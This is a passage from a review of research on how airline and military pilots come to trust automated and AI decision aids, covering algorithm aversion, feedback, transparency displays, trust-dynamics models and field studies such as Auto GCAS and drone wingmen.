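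Pagliari and colleagues propose that explanations raise the sense of agency, which makes a system more acceptable. Vantrepotte and colleagues then ran an experiment whose results are hard to reconcile with this proposal. Participants had to avoid a cloud of moving dots by going left or right. Sometimes they chose the direction, and sometimes they had to follow the computer's choice. The researchers also varied how often the computer was right and whether it displayed its confidence, and they analysed data from 34 people.

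Binding was strongest with the least reliable computer, at −159 milliseconds compared with −127 for the most reliable. But acceptance was higher for the most reliable computer than for the least reliable, with average satisfaction of 74 versus 39 and usefulness ratings of 67 versus 45. Having to follow the computer's choice did not weaken binding, and when the computer gave no confidence figure, binding was stronger on the trials where the computer chose.

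The researchers propose that binding reflects how much mental effort people invest in a task, and that an unreliable assistant demands more effort. If so, a pilot who has to watch a poor system closely could show strong agency and still dislike the system. Binding would then be a doubtful guide to whether pilots will accept automation, let alone trust it. Berberian also co-authored the 2012 experiment, the message experiments, the review and the dot experiment, so this part of the case depends heavily on one research group.

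### People who could adjust an algorithm

The best evidence that control changes behaviour comes from forecasting. People often stop using an algorithm once they learn that it is imperfect, even though such algorithms tend to forecast better than people. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) calls this algorithm aversion and reports that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it slightly.

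In their first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers offered them a statistical model and told them its estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% used them, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Among those who could overrule half of the forecasts, the condition most like a veto, 73% used the model.

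The second experiment tested how much control people needed. Among 816 people recruited online, 47% chose the model when they could not change it. When they could adjust it by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, the figures were 71%, 71% and 68%.

The last of these is hard to explain as protection from harm. Someone who always moved the forecast in the right direction by the full 2 percentiles would only cut the average error from 17.5 to 15.5, and participants with this option moved the forecasts by just 1.33 percentiles on average. They seem to have cared more about having some say in the result than about being able to correct it. That preference could be dangerous in a cockpit, because a designer could persuade pilots to use a system by giving them a control that does almost nothing. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that illusions of control raise ethical questions, but think such illusions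 may help keep an operator engaged.

Having a little control helped the forecasters only because it led them to use the model. In a third experiment, people who chose limited adjustment in the second round had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as people who used the model unchanged (18.2). People who could adjust it freely did worse (20.3), and people who relied on their own forecasts did worst (24.5). Dietvorst and colleagues caution that larger adjustments may help when the forecaster knows something the algorithm does not. Pilots are often in that position, since a captain may know about a sick passenger or a strange vibration that no sensor detects.

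People want to adjust advice from other people as well as from machines. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants forecasts from another person instead of an algorithm. Letting participants adjust the forecasts raised use of the person's forecasts from 21% to 41% and use of the algorithm's from 46% to 69%. A pilot who wants to make the final decision when an AI gives advice may want the same when a colleague gives it, for the same reason.

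The team repeated the main result with a different forecasting task, but the participants were students and online workers with a few dollars at stake, who differ greatly from airline captains. The researchers call for tests with professional forecasters. Aversion to algorithms is also not universal. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that it is hard to reconcile with how widely people rely on algorithmic advice in everyday life. In earlier work by Dietvorst's team, most people were happy to use an algorithm until they saw it make errors. The desire for control may therefore be strongest among people who know a system's faults, which pilots learn about in training.

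### Whether control replaces trust

All these forecasting percentages measure use, not trust, and a veto could increase use by making trust less necessary. For example, a passenger with their own brake pedal needs little trust in a stranger's driving.

A short calculation shows how large the effect could be. In the notation that SoarTech used for air combat, P(trust) is the pilot's estimate of how often the system succeeds and P(man) is the pilot's chance of success without it. Let *d* be the chance that the pilot catches a bad proposal. Assume that the pilot then finds a good alternative, and ignore the cost of rejecting good proposals. Using the system is the better choice when

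(1 − P(trust)) × (1 − *d*) < 1 − P(man).

The left side is the chance that the system makes an error and the pilot misses it, and the right side is the chance that the pilot goes wrong alone. Suppose the pilot alone chooses well 90% of the time. Without a veto, *d* is zero, so the pilot should use the system only if they believe it is right more than 90% of the time. If the pilot can catch four out of five errors, the threshold falls to 50%. A pilot who thinks the system is right only 60% of the time can then sensibly use it on every flight, without changing their opinion of it.

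In the first two forecasting experiments, far more people used the model when they could adjust it, but Dietvorst and colleagues found no interesting differences between the groups in their confidence in the model. If control can increase use without increasing confidence, that could explain why airline pilots care so much about the override while so few of them express confidence in AI.

A defender of the control view can answer that a pilot who checks each proposal learns how often the system is right, so control that begins as a substitute for trust can end up creating it. Suppose the pilot who starts at 60% holds that opinion about as firmly as if they had seen five proposals, three of them good. The veto makes it reasonable to try the adviser. If 38 of the next 40 proposals turn out to be sound, the estimate rises to 41 out of 45, or 91%, and the pilot now trusts the adviser enough to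 use it even without the veto. If only 20 of the 40 were sound, the estimate would fall to 51%, so checking raises trust only if the system is reliable.

In practice, pilots would gather this evidence slowly and with gaps. Diversions are rare, so most of those 40 cases would have to come from a simulator. A pilot who rejects an airport seldom finds out whether it would have been fine, and a safe landing doesn't prove the choice was good. A pilot with no authority over the decision could also learn from the same record if the system displayed its proposals and their results. The reply is therefore an argument for checking the system's proposals, and a veto helps mainly by giving the pilot a reason to check them.

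The third forecasting experiment, with 818 participants, comes closest to testing this view. In the first round of ten forecasts, half had to use the model unchanged, and the rest could adjust it, some by up to 10 percentiles and others freely. Everyone then learned their average error and chose a method for a second round. People who had been able to adjust the model were more satisfied with the process and ended with more confidence in the model relative to themselves. They were also more willing to give up control. In the second round, 30% of them chose to use the model without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way in the first.

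This result fits the view that control builds trust, but there is another possible explanation. The people who used the model unchanged made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they got no feedback on how well they could forecast. The others may have learned that they were worse at the task than they had thought, rather than that the model was better. Dietvorst and colleagues also suggest that satisfaction with the process may have influenced people's opinion of the model. Just over half of the people who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to keep adjusting them in the second round.

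## The view that feedback builds trust by making the system predictable

According to the predictability view, knowing what a system is about to do builds pilots' trust in it, even when they have no say in what it does. Feedback gives pilots accurate expectations, and when the system behaves as they expect, they become willing to depend on it. This would explain why messages improved acceptance in Le Goff's experiments even without a veto. Like the case for pilot control, the view began as an argument about safety.

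### The silent autopilot

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, blamed poor feedback for accidents in high-risk industries that critics in the 1980s often blamed on "overautomation". He based his argument in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) on three flights, and published it in a Royal Society journal in 1990.

In 1985 an outer engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The aircraft would have turned to the right, but the autopilot corrected for the loss until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

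On another flight, the autopilot compensated for a large fuel leak that was making one wing lighter. The crew discovered the leak because the flight engineer mentioned an odd gauge reading. While the engineer went to look at the wing, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right.

The third flight involved no automation. On an approach to Cape Cod in 1979, the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated. The first officer did not notice, because this captain rarely answered his calls anyway, and the aircraft crashed. Norman uses the case to argue that a lack of feedback causes the same trouble when a person is flying.

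He then asks the reader to imagine a captain who hands over the flying to either the autopilot or the first officer. To the captain, the flying is "automated" either way. The autopilot makes its corrections silently, but a first officer who had to keep turning the wheel further would probably remark on it, and the captain would start looking for the reason.

The crew with the fuel leak had the information available, since the autopilot was moving the wheel in front of them. When Norman later took part in an informal re-run in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the incident report. Pilots can therefore remain uninformed even when all the relevant data is in the cockpit.

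Norman thought designers neglected feedback because automation works without it and the crew needs it only when something unexpected happens. A programmer could easily write a warning for one known problem, such as a growing correction by the autopilot. But when Norman was writing, decades before conversational AI, nobody knew how to build equipment that would comment on any anomaly as a colleague does. He chose his three cases to illustrate a point about detecting problems, and they contain no evidence about trust.

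### Pilots surprised by their flight computers

Flight computers can also do things that pilots do not expect, which researchers call automation surprise. Wiener (1989), in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft*, studied Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines over three years. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about automation's effect on workload and errors. Among those with more than a year on the 757, about 55% agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and about 20% agreed that it had modes or features they did not understand.

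These percentages come from a summary by Sarter and Woods (1993) in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*. They sent a survey with the same statements to 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline, also asking them to describe incidents, and 135 replied. The ratings were similar to Wiener's, but the pilots' descriptions of incidents are more useful.

The largest group, 63 reports, concerned vertical navigation, the function that flies a programmed climb or descent. Many pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they could not anticipate how it would follow that path. One crew reached the point where the descent should have begun, with all the right systems engaged, and the aircraft stayed level. Air traffic control had earlier assigned a lower cruising altitude than planned, and the crew had not entered it in the computer. When they started the descent themselves,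 the aircraft descended at 6,000 feet per minute as the computer tried to get back to its path, which set off an alert at air traffic control. The computer followed its rules throughout, but the crew could not see which rule applied.

Another 28 reports described the system changing modes by itself. In 11 reports, the flight director (bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering) commanded movements that seemed inadequate or too abrupt, and some of these pilots said they had lost confidence in it. Their comments are the survey's most direct link between surprise and distrust.

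The pilots who reported surprises had full authority over the flight computer and could change its mode or disconnect it, so control had evidently not made it predictable to them. The counts do not show how often surprises happen, because Sarter and Woods asked pilots to report surprises and most did not reply.

About ten years after Wiener's study, *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, by Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, put some of his questions to 757 and 767 pilots at another airline and got nearly the same answers. Pilots with more experience of the automation also felt more comfortable with it. This may be because they had learned to predict it, but it could just as easily be because it had seldom failed them.

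### The Boeing 737 MAX

The first 737 MAX crews did not know about a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS operated in manual flight with the flaps up, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and it used only one sensor at a time. In its final report (2020), the US House transportation committee criticised Boeing for leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

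On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 after take-off from Jakarta. The pilots kept bringing the nose back up but did not identify the cause, and all 189 people on board died. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed several contributing factors, including the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training, the system's reliance on a single sensor, and the lack of a working alert for when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed.

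The faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019 that Boeing had assumed pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted MCAS movement, but had not tested their response with all these alerts going off together. A pilot who did not know MCAS existed had little chance of connecting the alerts to a single cause.

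Boeing and the American regulator had already issued instructions for handling the failure when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew switched off the electric trim as instructed but could not adjust the stabiliser by hand. Information about a system does not help much if the pilot physically cannot act on it.

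The pilots in both accidents had probably trusted the aircraft to handle like earlier 737s, but MCAS, a hidden function, made that expectation wrong. Neither accident shows how much they trusted MCAS itself, because pilots cannot trust or distrust something they have never heard of.

### From predictability to faith

The psychologist Bonnie Muir connected predictability to trust in 1987. She borrowed a theory about close relationships, in which trust grows in three stages, and applied it to machines:

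- **Predictability:** the machine behaves consistently enough for people to anticipate what it will do.
- **Dependability:** people conclude from its record, particularly when something was at risk, that they can count on it.
- **Faith:** people are willing to rely on it in situations they have not seen it handle.

A captain might first learn that a diversion adviser tends to recommend airports with long runways in strong winds. After it has recommended sensible airports when fuel was short, the captain starts to see it as dependable. Faith would mean accepting its advice the first time volcanic ash closes half the airports in range. Feedback matters most at the start, because the captain cannot tell whether the adviser behaved consistently without knowing what its recommendations were meant to achieve.

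Muir and Neville Moray found these stages in reverse order when they tested the theory in 1996, using a simulated pasteurisation plant. Faith mattered most to trust early on, followed by dependability and then predictability. People apparently trusted the new machine somewhat before they had any record to judge it by.

Air traffic controllers do something similar with new colleagues. For *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, Procter and Rouncefield (2026) observed two British operations rooms and interviewed controllers. When controllers worked with an unfamiliar colleague, they relied on the training and tests that had qualified that person, worked more formally and spelled out their intentions. They left more unsaid and took shortcuts with colleagues whose style they knew well. They also trusted their tools conditionally. From experience, colleagues and an understanding of how a tool worked, they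 learned to predict when it might be wrong and to recognise the unusual cases in which they should check its output.

In an influential 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See distinguished three kinds of information on which people can base trust in automation: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how well it has done it, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and purpose is why its designers built it.

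A pilot can learn something different from each kind of information. If the pilot knows only that the adviser gave good advice in 95 of its last 100 diversions (performance), the pilot can't tell whether today's proposal is a bad one. If the pilot also knows that the adviser does not factor in ice on the runway (process), the pilot has a reason to check its proposal on a freezing night. And if the pilot knows that the airline bought it to reduce missed connections (purpose), the pilot should be careful with its advice when a passenger is seriously ill.

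### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory turned these ideas into a model for designing displays. They based it on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives the elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, and finally projects what will happen next. The table lists the question each level of Chen's model covers, with invented messages for a flight that cannot land at Geneva.

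| Level | Question | Message to the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current action and plan | What is the system doing or trying to do? | "Recommending Lyon. New route ready for your approval." |
| 2. Reasons | Why? | "Lyon has a long runway and light crosswind. Zurich is better for connections, but its crosswind is above our limit." |
| 3. Projected outcome and uncertainty | What should I expect? | "Landing at 14:35 with 50 minutes of fuel left. 85% chance of landing on the first approach; less certain if the storm speeds up." |

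The levels are not numbered in order of value. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016) explain in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement* that a system can be transparent under Chen's model without all three levels. Someone in a hurry may need only the plan and the likely outcome, and reading the reasons could delay the decision too long.

Chen's levels describe information going from the system to the person. A later paper on the model, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, argues that when the system works as a teammate, information has to go both ways.

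### NASA's diversion planner

Sadler and colleagues tested transparency in the task of choosing where to divert a flight. NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner compares runways within 200 nautical miles of an aircraft based on weather, crosswind, runway length, terrain and other factors. It estimates the risk of each option and recommends the best. NASA was developing it for ground operators who would assist airliners with reduced crews. Twelve airline pilots played the operator, all but one with more than 10,000 flight hours.

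Each pilot worked through six scenarios under time pressure, with six aircraft to divert in each. They used each of three displays for two scenarios:

- **Baseline** gave the recommended airport and runway, the type of approach and the distance.
- **Value** added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 55%.
- **Logic** also added sentences explaining the factors behind the recommendation.

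The best option had an 80–100% chance of success for half of the aircraft and a 40–65% chance for the rest. With every display, pilots could open the weather reports and charts the planner had used, and they always made the final choice. Differences in authority therefore cannot explain differences in results between the displays.

Trust, measured with seven statements after each display, was lowest with Baseline and highest with Logic, and the effect of transparency was statistically significant. Pilots also checked less when they had more information:

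| What the pilot did | Baseline | Value and Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the weather or charts behind the recommendation | 62–65% | 28–44% |
| Looked at other options when the risk was low | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other options when the risk was high | 73% | 76–78% |

Sadler and colleagues found no significant effect of transparency on how often pilots agreed with the planner, so their results do not support the abstract's claim that agreement also increased with transparency. Pilots already followed between 73% and 95% of the recommendations, which left little room for an increase, and a study of 12 people can easily miss a modest one. Pilots followed significantly fewer of the recommendations for high-risk aircraft.

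The success percentage seems to have caused almost all of the drop in checking, since pilots checked about equally often with Value and Logic. The explanations may have improved pilots' opinion of the planner without changing what they did. If so, a designer who measured only trust would overestimate how much pilots used the explanations.

Less checking is not necessarily an improvement. The planner always recommended the option that its own algorithm rated best, so the experiment does not show whether pilots would have noticed a wrong percentage. (Explanations can also raise trust that a system does not deserve.)

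When the planner estimated a poor chance of success, pilots kept looking for a better airport. They apparently believed its estimate of the risk but not that it had found the best airport. In a later interview, one pilot suggested effectively the same decision method the planner already used. The Logic display explained the choice of airport, but pilots also needed to know that the planner had compared it with every other runway in range and found nothing safer.

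The study is good evidence that feedback can raise trust among experienced pilots, though its sample was small. Sadler and colleagues note that some earlier experiments found that transparency raised trust and others found no effect.

### Controllers who understood the agent and still did not trust it

Results may be mixed partly because transparency also reveals bad work. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked air traffic controllers to think aloud while watching two agents control a simulated sector. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and plans only its next instruction. The other, Falcon, calculates the best joint plan for all the aircraft that affect one another. The display marked the aircraft relevant to a decision and listed the latest instructions. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes.

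The controllers could often work out what an agent was doing, and then criticised its decisions. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was catching up with it, but the controllers considered the 12-knot difference negligible. In another case they could not understand why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. They appreciated seeing Falcon's full plans but found them harder to interpret.

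Trust depended on whether the controllers judged the agent professionally competent. One controller described becoming more and more negative as an agent repeated the same failure. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers may still not trust an agent whose behaviour is transparent and safe if that behaviour falls short of their standards.

A controller who learns that Hawk is overcautious can predict it better but has less reason to trust it, which is a problem for the simplest version of the predictability view. Muir's second stage allows for this, because people can find a machine consistent without finding it dependable. Feedback should raise or lower trust depending on how well it shows the machine to be working.

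The findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not give the number of controllers or report trust scores, and the controllers only watched, so they may have been more critical or less engaged than if they had worked with the agents. Experts can also misjudge an agent. An agent that optimises many routes at once may find a good plan that no controller would have thought of, and an expert could mistake it for incompetence.

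### Whether pilots have time for the information

Every message takes attention away from something else. Norman himself warned that feedback could become a "back-seat driver" and cited the overuse of alarms as an example of how not to inform people.

The evidence suggests that more transparent systems rarely increase workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments, about half in military settings, that compared more and less transparent systems. Workload increased with transparency in only two. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, they rated the task as more physically demanding, which the experimenters attributed to having more text to read.

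The benefits were clearest when people had to respond to a system's proposals, as they would with a diversion adviser. In several of these experiments, greater transparency helped people accept more of the correct proposals and reject more of the wrong ones. Transparency sped up responses in some experiments and slowed them in others.

In one of the reviewed experiments, licensed nuclear operators supervised an agent starting up a simulated power plant, while separate screens showed what the agent was doing. The operators reported no extra workload, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant itself. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate screens drew their attention away from the plant. In simpler experiments by the same team, displays placed next to the relevant components had improved detection. The placement of information can therefore matter as much as the amount,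 and a workload questionnaire may not reveal that a display is impairing monitoring.

The review provides only indirect evidence about pilots. Twelve of its 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, though the NASA planner study was an exception. Van de Merwe and colleagues did not select experiments for their findings on trust, so the review provides little evidence on whether transparency raises it. Later research on collision avoidance at sea, reported in *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, also found that transparency affected situation awareness and performance but not mental workload.

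A message saves time if reading it takes less time than the checking it replaces. In the NASA study, pilots checked the planner's data in roughly 64% of cases with the Baseline display and 37% with the other two. If a check took 40 seconds, the extra information would save 0.27 × 40, or about 11 seconds per diversion on average. A success percentage takes a second or two to read, so it would be worth displaying. A paragraph of reasons that took 20 seconds to read would take more time than it saved, so it would be worth displaying only if it led to better decisions. The calculation assumes that the skipped checks were unnecessary, which is only true if the planner is right.

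One possible solution is to vary the information with the operator's workload. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes this for people who supervise autonomous ships from the shore. Software would estimate the operator's state and adjust what it explains and when. A busy pilot might get only the plan and the likely outcome, with the reasons available later. But the pilot would then have to predict the display as well. If no explanation appeared, the pilot would need to know whether there was nothing to explain or the software had withheld an explanation.

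## The view that trust follows reliability

The air traffic controllers who watched Hawk and Falcon judged both agents largely on how competently they worked. The reliability view holds that most trust forms this way, as people keep track of a system's successes and failures. On this view, pilots will come to trust a diversion adviser that keeps finding good airports, whoever presses the button.

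Some pilots hold a version of this view. In TWZ's *Navy Fighter Pilots Need To Gain Trust In Pilotless Wingmen*, Mark Jbeily, a US Navy fighter tactics instructor, argues that naval aviators must be able to trust future drone wingmen as much as human ones, and that they will need to fly with the drones to build that trust.

### Trust in a simulated juice plant

John Lee and Neville Moray expressed the idea as an equation in 1992. Participants in their experiment ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant, whose two pumps and heater could each be run automatically or by hand. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes how participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust out of ten after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and dropped sharply after each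 fault.

Two things predicted the ratings: how efficiently the plant was running (its output divided by its input) and whether there had been a fault. To capture how trust changed over time, Lee and Moray added a memory of the previous trial. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, write the result as

T(t) = φ₁T(t−1) + A₁P(t) + A₁φ₂P(t−1) + A₂F(t) + A₂φ₃F(t−1) + a(t).

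T(t) is trust after trial t, P is performance and F marks a fault. A₁ and A₂ are the weights of performance and faults, the φ terms set how much carries over from the previous trial, and a(t) is random noise. Faults have their own term, so a fault can lower trust even when it barely affects the plant's output.

The experiment may have exaggerated the link between trust and performance. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) points out that the instructions told participants they would "assess the plant's performance" on four criteria, including trust. Participants might well have rated performance when asked about trust. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues add that the model doesn't explain why the effects should add together, and that anyone applying it elsewhere must decide what counts as performance and what counts as a fault.

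### How trust recovers after a fault

A simplified version of the equation shows how the record works. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. Trust and performance both run from 0 to 1, and after each flight

new trust = 0.6 × old trust + 0.4 × performance, minus 0.3 if there was a fault.

Suppose a pilot starts with full trust, and the system has one fault that does no damage, so performance stays at 1 throughout.

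| Flight | Calculation | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with the fault | 0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 − 0.3 | 0.70 |
| 2, no fault | 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 | 0.82 |
| 3, no fault | 0.6 × 0.82 + 0.4 | 0.89 |
| 4, no fault | 0.6 × 0.89 + 0.4 | 0.94 |

The pilot's trust falls by 0.30 in one flight and takes three good flights to recover most of that loss. Each good flight closes 40% of the remaining gap, so recovery slows as trust rises. If performance stayed at 0.8 without faults, trust would settle at 0.8, wherever it started. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), a dissertation based on the juice plant, likewise reports that the effects of a fault were spread over several trials.

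Newer models keep this structure but let good and bad performance affect trust differently. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) proposes a set of linear equations and a rule for switching between them, so that trust can fall faster than it rises.

### When people take over

A pilot who half trusts a system may still use it if the alternative is worse. In 1994 Lee and Moray reported that people choose automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the job by hand, and manual control when their self-confidence is higher. SoarTech similarly compares P(trust) with P(man), but P(man) is the pilot's actual chance of success, not the pilot's opinion of it. In Lee's dissertation, a model based on trust, self-confidence and individual bias explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in people's use of the three automatic controllers. The biases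 matched participants' general attitudes to automation.

In the example, a pilot whose self-confidence is 0.80 would take over after the fault, when trust is 0.70, and hand control back after one good flight. A pilot whose self-confidence is 0.90 would wait for three good flights. Two pilots who trust a system equally can therefore use it differently.

But trust recovers in the example only if the pilot keeps seeing the system perform well. A pilot who has switched it off may not see this, and could go on distrusting it long after engineers have fixed the fault.

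### What one mistake costs

Lee and Moray's participants saw only two faults. To study a system that is often wrong, Yang and colleagues gave 75 people, mostly young adults, a memory test with an unreliable assistant. Participants viewed 150 pictures, then completed 40 trials in which they identified which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial, they made an initial choice, received the assistant's recommendation, made a final choice and learned whether it was correct. They then rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 100. The assistant was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

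| First choice | Recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

These small changes added up, so that trust roughly reflected each assistant's reliability. After the last trial, average trust was 57 with the 70% assistant, 74 with the 80% assistant and 82 with the 90% assistant.

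A wrong recommendation lowered trust nearly three times as much as a correct one raised it. By a rough calculation from the averages in the table, trust would rise over time only if the assistant was right more than about 73% of the time. In a 2007 meta-analysis, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon arrived at a similar figure, 70%, for a different threshold, the reliability automation needs before using it improves people's performance.

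But people did not judge the assistant fairly. They penalised it less for a wrong recommendation if they had ignored the advice and got the right answer anyway, which Yang and colleagues call outcome bias. In a cockpit, this could make crews too forgiving of bad advice when the flight still landed safely. People also gave the assistant more credit for being right when they had been wrong themselves. Those generally inclined to trust machines ended up trusting this one more.

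### The system that takes over from F-16 pilots

Pilots have generally accepted Auto GCAS, the system that stops F-16s from hitting the ground, even though it takes over at the last moment without their approval. This fits poorly with the control view. To find out why pilots accept the system, Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who knew it well (*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, 2015).

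Pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its designers had set three principles, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. To learn what pilots would regard as interference, they had pilots fly towards terrain and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. Because the pilots might pull up earlier or later than they meant to, they also rated their anxiety afterwards. The tests gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the time within which Auto GCAS has to act. It starts when a pilot would no longer object to a takeover and ends at the last point when the aircraft's hardest pull-up would still clear the ground.

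Knowing that the system worked came second. Its designers aimed to prevent about 98% of such crashes, and the test pilots had seen it perform reliably in trials. Pilots also mentioned two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a takeover approaches, and the manoeuvre, a 5 g pull-up like the one they learn in training.

Pilots cared more about needless takeovers than about the crashes the system might miss, and a hypothetical example shows how experience could lead them to that view. Suppose a pilot makes 2,000 low passes in a career and is in real danger on one of them. If the system intervened needlessly on 1% of the passes, the pilot would experience about 20 false takeovers and one rescue. Trust based on personal experience would depend almost entirely on the false takeovers.

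Pilots in ordinary squadrons could also learn from other pilots' rescues. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 that Auto GCAS saved, in Syria. The system had saved four lives by September 2016, according to *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association. The article also covers the release of cockpit video from one of the rescues, which let other pilots see what the system had done.

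Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. They report that pilots generally received the system well, and that lives saved were among the influences on their trust as it evolved. They describe how opinions developed but do not report a measured rise in trust. They also found that pilots tended to blame faults on hardware problems. Lee and Moray's equation gives every fault the same weight, but these pilots evidently considered a fault's cause.

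A supporter of the control view could answer that pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, so they consent to it in advance even though they do not approve each takeover. Neither study compared pilots who had this option with pilots who did not, so its contribution is unknown. A better answer is that a false activation takes control from a pilot who is flying well, so pilots who dislike false activations may be objecting to the loss of control as much as to the error. The system is meant to act only when the pilot is disoriented or unconscious and has little useful control left to lose. The evidence from Auto GCAS therefore shows that pilots can trust a system without approving its decisions, but they may still care about control.

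### Trust during 200 hours of test flights

Auto GCAS acts for a few seconds, whereas the system described in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) flew a small two-seat aircraft from gate to gate, with a person supervising on board or from the ground. Tests from 2021 to 2023 produced about 200 hours of data.

Trust grew slowly during cruise, where the system always flew more precisely and comfortably than the test pilot. But pilots needed more trust in some phases of flight than in others. Wang and colleagues call the required level the trust threshold, and a person intervenes when it rises above their actual trust. The threshold rose with the risk during take-off and landing, so the pilot's hand hovering over the disengage switch did not necessarily mean that trust had fallen.

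Two findings fit the reliability view less well. Pilots sometimes preferred to taxi by hand because the system accelerated and braked so gently that they found it too slow. The engineers thought it was performing as designed, so the two groups could draw different conclusions from the same record. In tests that shake the aircraft at increasing frequencies to measure its stability, pilots also accepted stronger shaking when they were flying than when the system was, although they knew that the system had finer control. Wang and colleagues suggest that the sense of control and the physical stress of the motion together explain this preference.

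Although the study covered 200 hours, its trust ratings came from only two test pilots and three engineers, who reconstructed them afterwards from video and flight data. Several of the researchers also work for Ribbit, which develops the system.

Trust may change even when a system never fails. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) had 16 people use a simulated self-driving car that made no errors, without telling them it was error-free. Their equation for trust includes its previous level and whether the car is passing through a construction zone, but not the car's performance. The full model, which also covers perceived risk and workload, fitted several of the drivers well. These drivers may have been reasonable, since a car that copes with an empty street might do worse in a construction zone.

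### One faulty drone among four

If trust follows reliability, a pilot using several machines should trust each one according to its own record, but people do not always do this. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, cite a 2009 experiment by David Keller and Stephen Rice in which errors by an unreliable aid also reduced trust in reliable ones.

Joseph Lyons, Janine Mator and colleagues tested fighter pilots for this contagion in a realistic cockpit simulator. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that 13 experienced pilots each flew six missions with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone was unreliable. Mator and Piper write that this drone fell behind in formation and then corrected itself, and that the pilot had 20 seconds to report the problem. At the end of each mission, the pilot picked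 one drone to strike a ground target.

The faulty drone increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the other three. The researchers also gave some drones different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, thinking this might help pilots tell them apart, but it made no clear difference.

This result supports the reliability view better, because trust fell where the fault was and stayed up elsewhere. The evidence is weak, though, because a study of 13 people could easily miss a modest contagion effect, and a drone briefly lagging behind is not very alarming. Lyons himself told Dolan that other researchers need to repeat the study. Experience or the task may explain why the result differs from earlier laboratory work.

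### What predicts trust across many studies

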